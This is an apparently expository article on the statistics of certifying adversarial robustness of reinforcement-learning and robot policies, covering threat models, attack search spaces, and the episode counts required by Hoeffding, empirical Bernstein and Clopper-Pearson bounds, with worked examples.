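# How many evaluation episodes are needed to certify the adversarial robustness of a learned policy

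## What an attack search can show about a policy

Adversarial robustness is a trained system's ability to keep working when someone deliberately disturbs its inputs. In robotics and reinforcement learning, the system is usually a *policy*, the trained rule that picks an agent's actions. To test it, an evaluator usually lists candidate attacks, runs the policy under each one a limited number of times, and reports the attack that did the most damage. A few runs give only a rough estimate of the damage an attack does, and the evaluator is picking the highest of many such estimates. Statistical methods can determine fairly exactly how many runs are needed to trust that pick, but how much it shows about the policy depends on which attacks were on the list.

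### A surgical robot with an altered camera image

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked policies that control a da Vinci surgical robot in a laboratory. In one task, the gripper has to pick a small foam cube, which stands in for dead tissue, off a soft dummy wound and drop it in a container. The policy takes in a 224 by 224 pixel camera image and the arm's joint readings, and outputs arm movements. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from reset to end. The *return* is the total reward collected in an episode. If success earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average return is the success rate. The policy stays fixed during the evaluation.

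The *threat model* specifies everything an attacker may do. Here the attacker knows the policy's weights and can alter the video stream before it reaches the policy, but cannot send commands to the robot or touch its controller. For two of the three attack methods, a numerical limit also keeps the change to the image too small to notice. These rules still allow a vast number of attacks. An *attack configuration* is one attack with every setting fixed, including the method, the perturbation size and the number of optimisation steps. One method computes a single perturbation in advance and adds it to every frame. Another recomputes the perturbation for each frame, adjusting the pixels step by step to push the robot's movement as far as possible from the one it would otherwise have made. Running this second method with ten steps and with twenty counts as two configurations. The *search space*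 is the set of configurations the evaluator has declared, and K is its size when it is finite.

*Attack strength* is the expected damage a configuration does, measured here as the drop in success rate. One of the policies, built on the ACT architecture, succeeded in 90% of trials both with clean images and with random noise added. Its success rate fell to 60% under the fixed perturbation and to zero under the frame-by-frame attack. The measured strengths are therefore 0 for the noise, 0.3 for the fixed perturbation and 0.9 for the frame-by-frame attack.

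### Why the measured strength is random

Each of the three figures under attack comes from ten trials. Another ten could give a different count because the cube's position changes each time. In other settings, the variation comes from a policy that chooses its actions partly at random or an attack that starts from a random perturbation. The true strength is the average over infinitely many episodes, and the *estimation error* is the difference between the measured and true strength.

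Sampling error can be large with ten trials. The policy failed once under random noise and four times under the fixed perturbation. If the fixed perturbation were no worse than noise, at least four of the five failures would still occur under it about 15% of the time. Ten trials therefore do not establish that the fixed perturbation harms this policy more than noise does on this task, although Jin and colleagues also saw it cut another policy's success rate from 60% under noise to zero. The policy succeeded nine times under noise and never under the frame-by-frame attack, a split that chance would produce about six times in 100,000. The size of that effect is still uncertain, because a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten times in a row in nearly 6% of cases.

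A policy's success rate without an attack also varies with the episodes drawn. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. They reproduced its published success rate of 96% on the original set of episodes, but on independently drawn sets it succeeded 85 to 87% of the time, still without an attack. An evaluator who took the clean score from one set and the attacked score from another could therefore report a strength of 0.1 for an attack that does nothing. The researchers avoided this by running every attack on the same episodes, with the same random seeds, as its clean comparison. Over 300 episodes, changing the goal image by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel reduced success from 87% to 32%, a drop too large to be plausibly explained by the draw of episodes. Random noise of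 twice that size had negligible effect.

### Three claims

The *best-found attack* is the configuration with the highest measured strength among those tried. An evaluator who reports it may intend any of three claims.

1. This attack has about this strength.
2. No attack in the declared search space is much stronger.
3. No attack in the threat model is much stronger.

The *tolerance* ε makes "much" precise: it is how far the best attack found may fall below the strongest attack in the stated set and still count as near-optimal. Because an unlucky run of episodes can mislead any evaluator, each claim also has a *failure probability* δ, the chance over the randomness of the evaluation that the claim is false. From here on, the running case scales attack strength to between 0 and 1 and uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

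The claims differ in whether they cover attacks the evaluator did not run. A claim about one attack's strength requires only that attack's episodes. A claim about the search space covers every configuration on the declared list, including any the evaluator skipped. A claim about the threat model covers every perturbation the attacker is allowed to apply, whether or not a known method would produce it. No finite set of episodes supports that last claim without a further argument about the attacks that are not on the list.

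### From attack to robustness

A policy's worst-case performance is its expected return under the most damaging attack that the threat model permits. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, define it as a minimum over all allowed perturbations and point out that nobody can compute it in practice: finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, and the number of possible courses an episode can take grows exponentially with its length. Hence the search. But a minimum over a set is never greater than the value at any one member of the set, so

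worst-case performance ≤ expected return under the attack found.

A policy's performance under any attack that has been found is an upper bound on its worst-case performance. An attack that does great harm therefore shows that the policy is not robust, but if the attack does little harm, worst-case performance could still be anywhere from that level down to zero. In the foam-cube task, an evaluator who stopped at the fixed perturbation would have reported a 60% success rate under attack, even though the frame-by-frame method was already available.

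The same asymmetry appears in image classification. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) observed that any particular adversary gives only a lower bound on the true adversarial risk, which is the average loss when each input suffers its worst allowed perturbation. The paper called the difference between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that adversary. Stronger attacks revealed a large difference for two published defences, cutting accuracy from 75% to zero for one and from 75% to below 10% for the other. A third defence, which trains the model on attacked images, stayed at about 47%. Because higher loss means worse performance, a lower bound on loss is an upper bound on performance. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes attacks as assessing upper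 bounds on worst-case robustness, while lower bounds require proof. Such a proof is called a *robustness certificate*. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives an early example, which covers all attacks on a given small network and input.

Of the three claims, only the one about the threat model limits how much damage any attack in that model can do. Suppose that a policy succeeds 90% of the time undisturbed, that the best attack found has a true strength of 0.3, meaning it lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, and that no attack in the threat model is more than 0.1 stronger. Then no attack in the threat model has a strength above 0.4, so the policy succeeds at least half the time against all of them. If the 0.1 limit applies only to the search space, that guarantee covers the attacks in the search space and no others. A near-optimal attack also doesn't imply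 a robust policy. An attack that drives the success rate to zero is optimal over the whole threat model because no attack can lower the rate further, yet the policy fails every time.

### Where the shortfall comes from

The best-found attack can fall short of the strongest permitted attack for three reasons, and they add up exactly. In true strengths,

strongest in threat model − best-found
= (strongest in threat model − strongest in search space)
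+ (strongest in search space − strongest tried)
+ (strongest tried − best-found).

The top bracket is the gap between the search space and the threat model. The middle bracket is the *coverage gap*. The bottom bracket is the gap caused by estimation error. It would be zero with exact measurements, because the evaluator would then always pick the strongest attack tried.

A toy threat model permits only four attacks. The policy never fails unless it is attacked, so an attack's strength is the probability that it makes an episode fail. The evaluator has put three of the attacks in the search space and run two of them for ten episodes each.

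| Attack | True strength | In search space | Episodes | Failures | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | yes | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | yes | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.55 | yes | 0 | – | – |
| D | 0.80 | no | 0 | – | – |

The evaluator reports A because A had a lucky run and B an unlucky one. A's true strength is 0.30, but the threat model permits an attack of strength 0.80. Of the 0.50 shortfall, 0.25 arises because D was never in the search space, 0.15 because the evaluator did not run C, and 0.10 because ten episodes put A and B in the wrong order. With ten episodes each, A scores higher than B 24% of the time and ties with it another 17%.

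The published figure would be 0.50, which overstates A by a wide margin. Picking the highest of several noisy measurements tends to produce an overestimate, which is why the bound on worst-case performance holds for an attack's true strength but only approximately for its measured strength.

Running more episodes per configuration reduces estimation error but doesn't narrow the other two gaps. At 100 episodes each, A scores higher than B about 6% of the time, and at 1,000 roughly once in a million. The evaluator then almost always reports B, the stronger of the two, but the shortfall is still 0.40. B is not near-optimal within the search space at a tolerance of 0.1, because C is 0.15 stronger. To close the coverage gap, the evaluator has to run C. To close the gap between the search space and the threat model, someone has to think of D or prove that nothing outside the list is much stronger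 than what is on it. On a fixed budget, any extra episodes used to distinguish A from B leave fewer for testing C.

### How much depends on the attack settings

The differences between configurations are large, and they change from one policy to the next. The fullest evidence comes from *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), which tested policies for simulated walking and hopping robots. Each attacker learns to alter the robot's readings of its own state, within a fixed limit, by training a neural network against the policy under test. That training has its own settings, such as learning rates. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou built 2,328 attackers for every policy, from three families: Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200.

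In one comparison, researchers trained six policies with different defences and ran 432 PA-AD settings against each. The strongest 5% of settings for each policy overlapped little with those for the others. An evaluator who tunes an attack on one policy and reuses the settings on another is therefore likely to test the second policy with a weak attack and overestimate its robustness.

The choice of attack family matters as much. One policy for a two-legged walker, trained against a learned attacker, earned a return of 5,781 when undisturbed. The strongest of 600 SA-RL attackers reduced this to 4,701 (81%), while the strongest Robust SARSA attacker reduced it to 1,624 (28%). Each attacker ran for 1,000 episodes, so sampling noise accounts for only some tens of points in that gap of about 3,000. An evaluation that used only SA-RL would have measured the return under that attack precisely but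 greatly overestimated the policy's robustness. Against another defence on the same walker, SA-RL did more damage than Robust SARSA (401 left, against 803), so neither attack is always the stronger one.

These returns are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the episodes. They are steadier than ordinary averages, but an attack that makes the robot fall in one episode out of five could leave them almost unchanged. Attack strength, as defined above, is an expectation over all episodes, so it would reflect those falls.

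Attack settings can also reverse the order of two defences. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) used the same number of attackers on a simulated running robot. Under Robust SARSA alone, a defence called RaC-Radial scored 4,681 and a rival scored 4,614. Under SA-RL, RaC-Radial's score fell to 3,728, while the rival's was 4,620.

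Other kinds of system show the same dependence. Bhosikar and colleagues, whose attack steers the planner towards a false scene, found that rendering that scene carelessly could both hide real weaknesses and suggest ones that do not exist. The search method matters even when the list of attacks stays the same. On one set of Atari games, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured an average normalised drop in reward of 0.446 with random search and 1.034 with their own method, *WMAttack*. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) had already argued, for image classifiers, that researchers should actively demonstrate that their attack is strong enough.

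Testing one policy against 2,328 attackers, with 1,000 episodes for each, takes 2.3 million episodes. Andam and colleagues put the full sweep, including training the attackers, at about 1,382 processor-hours for one defence on one simulated robot. An evaluator with a tenth of that processor time has to use fewer attackers, fewer episodes per attacker, or both.

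## Equal numbers of episodes for every attack

The simplest plan is to run m episodes under each of the K attack configurations in the search space and report the configuration with the highest average damage. This plan tries every configuration, so the coverage gap is zero, and only estimation error can make the best-found attack fall short of the strongest in the search space. The evaluator needs an m large enough to keep that shortfall within the tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

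### The error for a single attack

Each episode gives one score for damage. In the running case the score lies between 0 and 1. It might be 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it succeeds. (Strictly, an attack's strength is the rise in the failure rate over the undisturbed rate, but the undisturbed rate is the same for every attack, so subtracting it doesn't change their order.) In general the score lies in an interval of width B, the range. The average of the m scores is the measured strength, and Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that this average is off by t or more:

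P(|measured strength − true strength| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²/B²),

where exp(x) is e to the power x. The bound for an error in one direction is exp(−2mt²/B²), and, as MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* sets out, applying it in both directions gives the factor 2. With B = 1 and t = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.21 at 100 episodes, which is no limit at all on a probability. It falls to just under 0.05 at 738 episodes and to 0.013 at 1,000.

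The episodes must be independent, and each score must lie in an interval that the evaluator knows in advance. The evaluator must also fix m beforehand, because stopping as soon as the average looks high would bias the average. Under these conditions, the inequality holds for any m and any distribution of scores within the interval.

In *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) had a computer check the proof and applied the result to the returns of a policy's episodes. Their proof shows which steps use each condition.

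1. Let Z be the sum of the m deviations from the true mean. For any s > 0, Z is at least mt exactly when exp(sZ) is at least exp(smt).
2. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. The chance that Z reaches mt is therefore at most exp(−smt) times the mean of exp(sZ).
3. Because the episodes are independent, the mean of exp(sZ) is the product of m separate means, one for each episode.
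4. Because each score lies in an interval of width B, each of those means is at most exp(s²B²/8).
5. The bound is now exp(−smt + ms²B²/8). It is smallest at s = 4t/B², where it equals exp(−2mt²/B²).

If the episodes are dependent, step 3 fails. If the range is unknown, step 4 has no number to put in.

### From one attack to K

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the 100 attacks' averages is off by t or more is at most the sum of the separate chances. An evaluator who wants an overall failure probability of at most δ can therefore allow each of the K attacks a failure probability of δ/K, which is 0.0005 in the running case. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K averages are then within t of their true values.

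Errors below ε/2 are small enough. In that case

true strength of the winner
≥ measured strength of the winner − ε/2
≥ measured strength of the strongest attack − ε/2
≥ true strength of the strongest attack − ε.

The middle line holds because the winner has the highest measured strength. For example, suppose the strongest attack has a true strength of 0.60 and every error is below 0.05. That attack then measures above 0.55, while any attack with a true strength of 0.50 or less measures below 0.55, so it can't win.

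It remains to put t = ε/2 into Hoeffding's inequality and require that the K bounds add up to at most δ:

2K exp(−mε²/(2B²)) ≤ δ.

Solving for m gives

m = (2B²/ε²) ln(2K/δ),

rounded up to a whole number.

The same calculation bounds the damage that the strongest attack in the search space can do. When every average is within ε/2 of the true value, the strongest attack's true strength is within ε/2 of the highest average. If ε is 0.1 and the highest average is 0.40, no attack in the search space has a true strength above 0.45, and the attack with the highest average is overestimated by at most 0.05.

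An evaluator who wants to find a near-optimal attack but doesn't need to estimate its strength can run slightly fewer episodes. It is enough that the strongest attack's average isn't too low and no other attack's average is too high. This leaves K possible errors instead of 2K, which removes the 2 inside the logarithm and saves about 139 episodes per configuration in the running example.

### The count in the running case

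With B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula becomes 200 ln(40K).

| Attack configurations (K) | Episodes per configuration (m) | Total episodes (mK) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 11,990 |
| 100 | 1,659 | 165,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2,120,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 3,501,000,000 |

With a single configuration, there are no others to compare, so the 738 episodes only measure its strength to within 0.05. Every tenfold increase in K adds about 461 episodes per configuration. The growth is slow because the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially with m. The extra episodes make a large error ten times less likely for each configuration, which offsets having ten times as many configurations.

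The total grows slightly faster than K, because each configuration needs more episodes as K increases. Going from 100 configurations to 1,000 multiplies the total by 12.8. At one minute per episode, a physical robot would have to run continuously for 115 days to test 100 configurations and for about four years to test 1,000. *PAC Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandit and Markov Decision Processes* calls a total that grows like (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) the naive bound, since unequal allocation can remove the K from the logarithm.

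An evaluator whose budget is already fixed can turn the formula round to find the tolerance that it supports:

ε = B √(2 ln(2K/δ)/m).

The surgical-robot experiment had ten trials under each of three kinds of disturbance, including random noise. For K = 3 and m = 10, the tolerance is 0.98 on a scale that ends at 1, so the guarantee is nearly useless. Ten trials were still enough to distinguish the frame-by-frame attack from noise, because that comparison was between two particular results, whereas the tolerance has to hold whatever the true strengths are.

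Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou did much better, running 1,000 episodes for each of 2,328 attackers. If the returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the evaluator compared ordinary averages, 1,000 episodes per attacker would support a tolerance of 0.15. A tolerance of 0.1 would require 2,289 episodes per attacker, raising the total from 2.3 million to 5.3 million.

### Precision, confidence and range

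The other quantities in the formula differ greatly in how much they change the number of episodes needed. The table starts from the running example with 100 configurations and changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Episodes per configuration | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,659 | 165,900 |
| Tolerance halved, to 0.05 | 6,636 | 663,600 |
| Failure probability ten times smaller, at 0.005 | 2,120 | 212,000 |
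| Range doubled, to 2 | 6,636 | 663,600 |

Lowering the failure probability δ from one in twenty to one in a million multiplies the required number of episodes per configuration by only 2.3, to 3,823. A tenfold smaller δ has the same effect on m as a tenfold larger K, since only the ratio K/δ enters the formula.

High precision takes many episodes because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of their number. The evaluator therefore looks for a near-optimal attack rather than the strongest one. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) proves a similar result for choosing among causal models: if the best candidate leads every other by a margin Δ and every error is below Δ/2, the best candidate wins. Finding the strongest attack when it leads the runner-up by 0.01 would therefore require errors below 0.005, which takes about 166,000 episodes for each of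 100 configurations. The evaluator also doesn't know the margin in advance, and it may be zero.

The number of episodes m depends on the ratio of the range B to the tolerance ε. Measuring the return in cents instead of dollars multiplies both B and ε by 100 and leaves m unchanged. Widening the range while keeping the same tolerance requires more episodes. Suppose the evaluator runs every episode twice from the same start, with and without the attack, and scores the difference in outcome. The score can now be −1, 0 or 1, so the range doubles to 2 and m quadruples, even though pairing usually makes the average vary less. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't reflect that reduction because it depends only on the range. Bentkus (2004) reports in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that Hoeffding's bounds were not improved until 1995, but narrower intervals are now available for scores that vary little.

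Dividing by the undisturbed return does not guarantee a range of 1 either. Guo and colleagues measure damage as the drop in return divided by the size of the undisturbed return plus one. On the Atari game Private Eye, the average damage was 7.146 for the best setting of one attack family and −3.286 for the best setting of another, where the negative value means that the agent did better under attack. If both averages use the same undisturbed return, single-episode scores on this game must span at least 10.4, because an average can't lie outside the range of its scores. With that range, 100 configurations at a tolerance of 0.1 need about 180,000 episodes each, over 100 times as many as for a range of 1.

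### The same calculation for choosing a policy

Researchers use this argument to select good policies as well as harmful attacks. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) study how many episodes a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best possible one. Each episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and H.

Their algorithm first runs a learning procedure several times independently. Each run produces one candidate policy, which has at least an even chance of being within ε/3 of the best possible. The number of runs is log₂(2/δ), rounded up, so a failure probability of 0.05 gives six candidates. The chance that all six fall short is at most 1 in 64. The algorithm then runs each of the K candidates for

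M = (9H²/(2ε²)) ln(4K/δ)

new episodes, rounded up, and returns the candidate with the highest average return.

This is the formula for m with a range of H, a tolerance of 2ε/3 and a failure probability of δ/2. The proof allows an error of ε/3 on each candidate, so the selection can lose at most 2ε/3. The remaining ε/3 covers the difference between the best candidate and the best possible policy, and the other half of δ covers the chance that no candidate is good enough. If ε is a tenth of H and δ is 0.05, each candidate needs 2,779 episodes.

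An evaluator of attacks can copy the selection step but usually not the step that produces the candidates. Each run of the learning procedure is proven to have at least an even chance of producing a good candidate, but there is no such guarantee for a list of attack settings. This matters when the search space is too large to try in full.

The selection step also relies on episodes that weren't used to produce the candidates. Many attackers are trained networks, and the episodes used to train an attacker can't count towards its m. Training may have favoured that attacker precisely because the policy did badly in those episodes.

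### What counts as an independent episode

Zamir and colleagues use one return per episode as their sample, even though each episode contains H rewards, because steps within an episode are not independent. If the robot drops the foam cube at step 50, it is likely to earn nothing at any later step.

Treating steps as samples can make an evaluation look far more precise than it is. Suppose a policy earns a reward of either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal chances, depending on where the cube starts. An evaluator runs ten episodes of 1,000 steps and uses m = 10,000 in Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an apparent 95% margin of ±0.014. But the average reward can only be a multiple of 0.1, so it is within 0.014 of the true value of 0.5 only if exactly five episodes succeed. That happens about 25% of the time, so the interval misses the true value in about three out of four evaluations,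 when it should miss in at most one out of 20. The correct sample size is the number of episodes, m = 10, which gives a margin of ±0.43.

Azuma's extension of Hoeffding's inequality allows some dependence, but it requires each term's expected deviation to be zero given everything that came before. Rewards within an episode don't meet that condition, since the expected reward after a dropped cube is below average.

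Yeager and colleagues give a medical example in which a policy sets insulin doses before three meals a day, and each day is one episode. Ten days of records therefore contain ten returns, not 30 independent samples. Even treating those ten returns as independent needs justification, because a patient's condition can carry over from one day to the next. A simulator avoids this problem by resetting fully between episodes, but a physical robot may heat up or drift out of calibration over a long session.

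If the policy, the attack and the simulator are all deterministic, repeating an episode from the same start position adds no information, so running 50 start positions 20 times each gives at most 50 different results. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the evaluator draws a new start position for every episode from the distribution that the claim is about. A fixed benchmark set may not represent that distribution. The block-pushing planner, for example, had a lower success rate on newly drawn episodes.

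### Attacks that resemble each other

Episodes need to be independent only within a single configuration. Different configurations can share start positions and random draws. The union bound holds however their errors are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. It therefore holds even when many configurations are nearly identical, such as the same attack with 19, 20 and 21 optimisation steps.

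But correlation makes the bound loose. Suppose 100 configurations form ten groups of ten, and all ten in each group give identical scores when run from the same starts. Then only ten different averages could be off, so 1,199 episodes would be enough, while the formula gives 1,659. If all 100 configurations gave identical scores, 738 would be enough. In the running case, ignoring correlation among 100 configurations can therefore multiply the number of episodes by at most 2.25.

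When the errors are independent, the union bound is only slightly loose. If each of 100 independent averages has a 0.0005 chance of being off, the chance that at least one is off is 4.88%, and the union bound gives 5%. Even nearly identical attacks can have independent errors if the evaluator runs them on separately drawn episodes. To justify a smaller K, the evaluator would therefore have to show that the errors are correlated, not just that the attacks have similar settings.

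### Counting the configurations

K is the number of fully specified attacks the evaluator could choose from. If every combination of settings is allowed, K is the product of the numbers of options for each setting. For example, four attack methods, five perturbation sizes, three step counts and two starting rules give 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 attacks. Eslami counts the same way when a test combines several choices. The logarithm in his bound contains the number of candidate models times the number of experiments times the number of ways to compare the results.

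If the options depend on the attack method, the evaluator multiplies the numbers of options within each method, then adds the products. Guo and colleagues publish ranges for five attack methods on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Perturbation size is measured in brightness levels out of 255. An allocation rule determines whether the attack spends the same effort at every decision or varies it with the policy's confidence. If every whole number in a range is an option and all other settings stay fixed, the count is as follows.

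| Method | Perturbation sizes | Step counts | Allocation rules | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 2–20 (19 options) | 4–24 (21) | 2 | 798 |
| APGD-DLR | 2–20 (19) | 4–24 (21) | 2 | 798 |
| FAB | 2–20 (19) | 6–32 (27) | 2 | 1,026 |
| PhysCond-WMA | 2–20 (19) | 6–32 (27) | 2 | 1,026 |
| Square Attack | 2–16 (15) | 20–160 (141) | 2 | 4,230 |
| Total | | | | 7,878 |

In the running case, 7,878 configurations need 2,533 episodes each, about 20 million in all. Allowing only even-numbered settings cuts K to 2,136 and the total to 4.9 million, but the number per configuration only falls to 2,272. A rough count of K is therefore good enough for setting m, while the total depends heavily on how fine the grid is. With the coarser grid, the guarantee no longer covers the odd-numbered settings. If a setting can take any real value, K is infinite, and the formula can't be used until the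 evaluator chooses a finite grid or finds another argument for the values in between.

K also has to count every configuration that could have been selected as the best. An evaluator who runs 100 attacks, discards the 90 weakest and reports the best of the other ten still has K = 100, since any of the 100 could have had a lucky run. Published ranges can be too narrow to give the right K. For six of 26 Atari games, the best attack that Guo and colleagues report has a perturbation size of 22 or 26, above the published upper limit of 20. Their paper says the exact values may vary with hardware and budget, but the K for a guarantee has to come from the ranges actually used.

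### The random seed is not an ordinary setting

A random seed initializes a program's random number generator and determines all its later draws. Guo and colleagues include the seed in their formal definition of an attack configuration, along with the perturbation size and the number of steps. According to their appendix, the seeds followed the evaluator's configuration for each run and were the same for all the search methods compared. Taking the definition literally and searching for the most damaging seed would cause problems.

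If the seed fixes everything random in the episode, including the start position, rerunning a configuration always gives the same outcome. The search then finds unlucky episodes instead of strong attacks. If a policy fails 10% of the time when undisturbed and an attack has no effect, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 seeds gives a failure. The evaluator would report a 100% failure rate for that attack, although a real attacker can't choose where the cube starts.

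Suppose instead that each seed starts a separate batch of episodes. All the batches for one attack measure the same true strength, but the evaluator picks the highest of their averages. Attack A in the earlier example has a true strength of 0.30, but with ten batches of ten episodes, there is an 80% chance that at least one batch averages 0.50 or more. The union bound can allow for this, but it requires many episodes. For 100 attacks with ten seeds each, K is 1,000 and the total is 2.12 million episodes, or 21,200 per attack. Pooling each attack's 21,200 episodes into one average would support a tolerance of 0.028 instead of 0.1.

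The remedy is to run each attack on episodes with newly drawn seeds and average the results. The evaluator can use the same list of seeds for every attack and record it so that others can repeat the run.

Some seeds do belong in the search space. If a seed only determines the random starting point from which the attacker computes a fixed perturbation, the attacker can try several seeds in advance and keep the most damaging one. Each seed then defines a different attack with its own true strength, so each one counts towards K. The start positions and the policy's own random choices must still vary between episodes.

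## Narrower intervals and pass-or-fail scoring

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible scores, so its margin has to be wide enough for the most scattered scores in that range. For scores from 0 to 1, the most scattered case is half 0s and half 1s, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an attack's scores all lie between 0.25 and 0.35, their average is far more reliable, but Hoeffding's margin stays the same. The evaluator can't cut the range to 0.1 after seeing the scores, because a score of 1 may be possible but rare. The evaluator can instead save episodes by including the measured spread in the calculation, or by scoring each episode as a pass or a fail, for which exact probabilities are available.

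### Using the measured spread

If the evaluator knew the variance V of an attack's scores, Bennett's inequality would give a narrower margin. For scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true strength − measured strength ≤ √(2V ln(1/δ)/m) + ln(1/δ)/(3m).

The first term is proportional to the standard deviation. The second comes from the range, but it shrinks in proportion to m rather than √m, so it matters little when m is large. In practice the evaluator doesn't know V. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance V̂, which is the sum of the squared deviations from the average, divided by m − 1. Their empirical Bernstein bound is

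true strength − measured strength ≤ √(2V̂ ln(2/δ)/m) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)).

The proof combines Bennett's inequality with a bound that the true standard deviation exceeds the measured one by at most √(2 ln(2/δ)/(m − 1)). Each fails with probability at most δ/2. Allowing for the excess in standard deviation adds about 2 ln(2/δ)/m to the margin, which raises Bennett's factor of 1/3 to 7/3.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, this bound requires independent episodes, a known range and an m fixed in advance. It also holds in the other direction. To cover K attacks in both directions, the evaluator replaces 2/δ with 4K/δ.

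*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives narrower intervals from a gambling game. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether an attack's true strength could be 0.5. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each episode's score before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the true strength were 0.5. If it is 0.5, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The evaluator therefore rules out 0.5 if the money reaches 1/δ. The interval consists of all the values that the same test does not rule out.

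In the simplest version, each episode multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(score − 0.5), where λ is the stake. A stake of −1 makes money when the score is below 0.5. If every score is 0.3, the money grows by a factor of 1.2 per episode and passes 20 after 17 episodes, which rules out a mean score of 0.5 at δ = 0.05. The one-directional form of Hoeffding's inequality needs 38 episodes. A stake of −2 would need only nine, but a single score of 1 would leave the gambler with nothing. The stakes affect the interval's width but not its validity, as long as each stake depends only on earlier episodes.

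This method also requires a known range. The scores don't have to be independent, as long as each has the same expected value whatever the earlier scores were. The full betting interval needs numerical computation, but Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give a simpler version with an explicit formula. In large samples, the simpler version's margin approaches 2σ times Hoeffding's, where σ is the true standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator doesn't need to know σ. Both versions can also produce intervals that stay valid when the evaluator checks the data repeatedly.

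### A low-variance example

The running case has 100 attacks and 1,659 episodes for each. Suppose the scores under one attack have a standard deviation of 0.05. The margins below hold for all 100 attacks at once with probability 0.95.

| Method | Margin for this attack |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | ±0.050 |
| Maurer and Pontil | ±0.018 |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, explicit formula | about ±0.009 |

The range term accounts for about 0.013 of the 0.018 margin from Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound. To reach a margin of 0.05, their bound needs 517 episodes instead of Hoeffding's 1,659, and it would still need 421 if the scores didn't vary at all. At 1,659 episodes, its margin is wider than Hoeffding's when the standard deviation is above about 0.36. For scores of 0 or 1, it is therefore narrower only if the failure rate is below about 15% or above about 85%. The evaluator has to choose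 the method beforehand, because computing both intervals and reporting the narrower one can raise the chance of error.

Using the measured spread also reduces the number of pairs needed to estimate the paired differences described earlier, which was 6,636 with Hoeffding's inequality. If the attack turns a success into a failure in 10% of pairs and never does the reverse, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, and Maurer and Pontil's bound requires about 1,970 pairs.

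With either method, an evaluator has to guess the standard deviation before choosing m, perhaps from a short pilot run. If the guess is too low, the final margin is wider than planned, but the interval is still valid.

### Counting failures exactly

When each episode either passes or fails, an attack's failure rate determines the whole distribution of its scores. The number of failures k in m independent episodes is binomial, and the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, uses that distribution directly. Its upper end is the failure probability p that solves

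Σ C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of m. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures. A higher p would make that chance smaller than δ, so the evaluator rules it out. The lower end comes from the chance of k or more failures in the same way, and an interval with both ends uses δ/2 for each.

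The interval is exact, meaning that its error probability never exceeds δ for any m and p. The usual approximation, the average plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, doesn't guarantee this. For example, if an attack causes no failures in ten episodes, the approximate margin is zero.

In the surgical-robot experiment, the frame-by-frame attack made all ten trials fail. At δ = 0.05, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the policy's failure rate under this attack is 74%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 61%.

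The calculation is simplest when no episode fails. The chance of m clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ᵐ, and setting it equal to δ gives

m = ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − p)).

To show with 90% confidence that one attack's failure rate is at most 5%, the evaluator needs 45 clean episodes. Hoeffding's inequality would need 461. For K configurations, the union bound puts δ/K in place of δ:

m = ln(K/δ)/ln(1/(1 − p)).

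Nine configurations need 88 clean episodes each, or 792 in total. The running case, with 100 configurations and δ = 0.05, needs 149 per configuration. When every configuration passes, the evaluator knows that none of them makes the policy fail more than 5% of the time. Which attack is strongest then hardly matters, since all the failure rates lie within 0.05 of one another.

A plan that allows no failures needs relatively few episodes, but it rejects many good policies. If the true failure rate is 1% under each of the nine configurations, the chance of completing all 792 episodes without a failure is about 1 in 2,900. Running 284 episodes per configuration and allowing up to six failures in each gives the same 90% guarantee, and the same policy passes all nine tests about 79% of the time.

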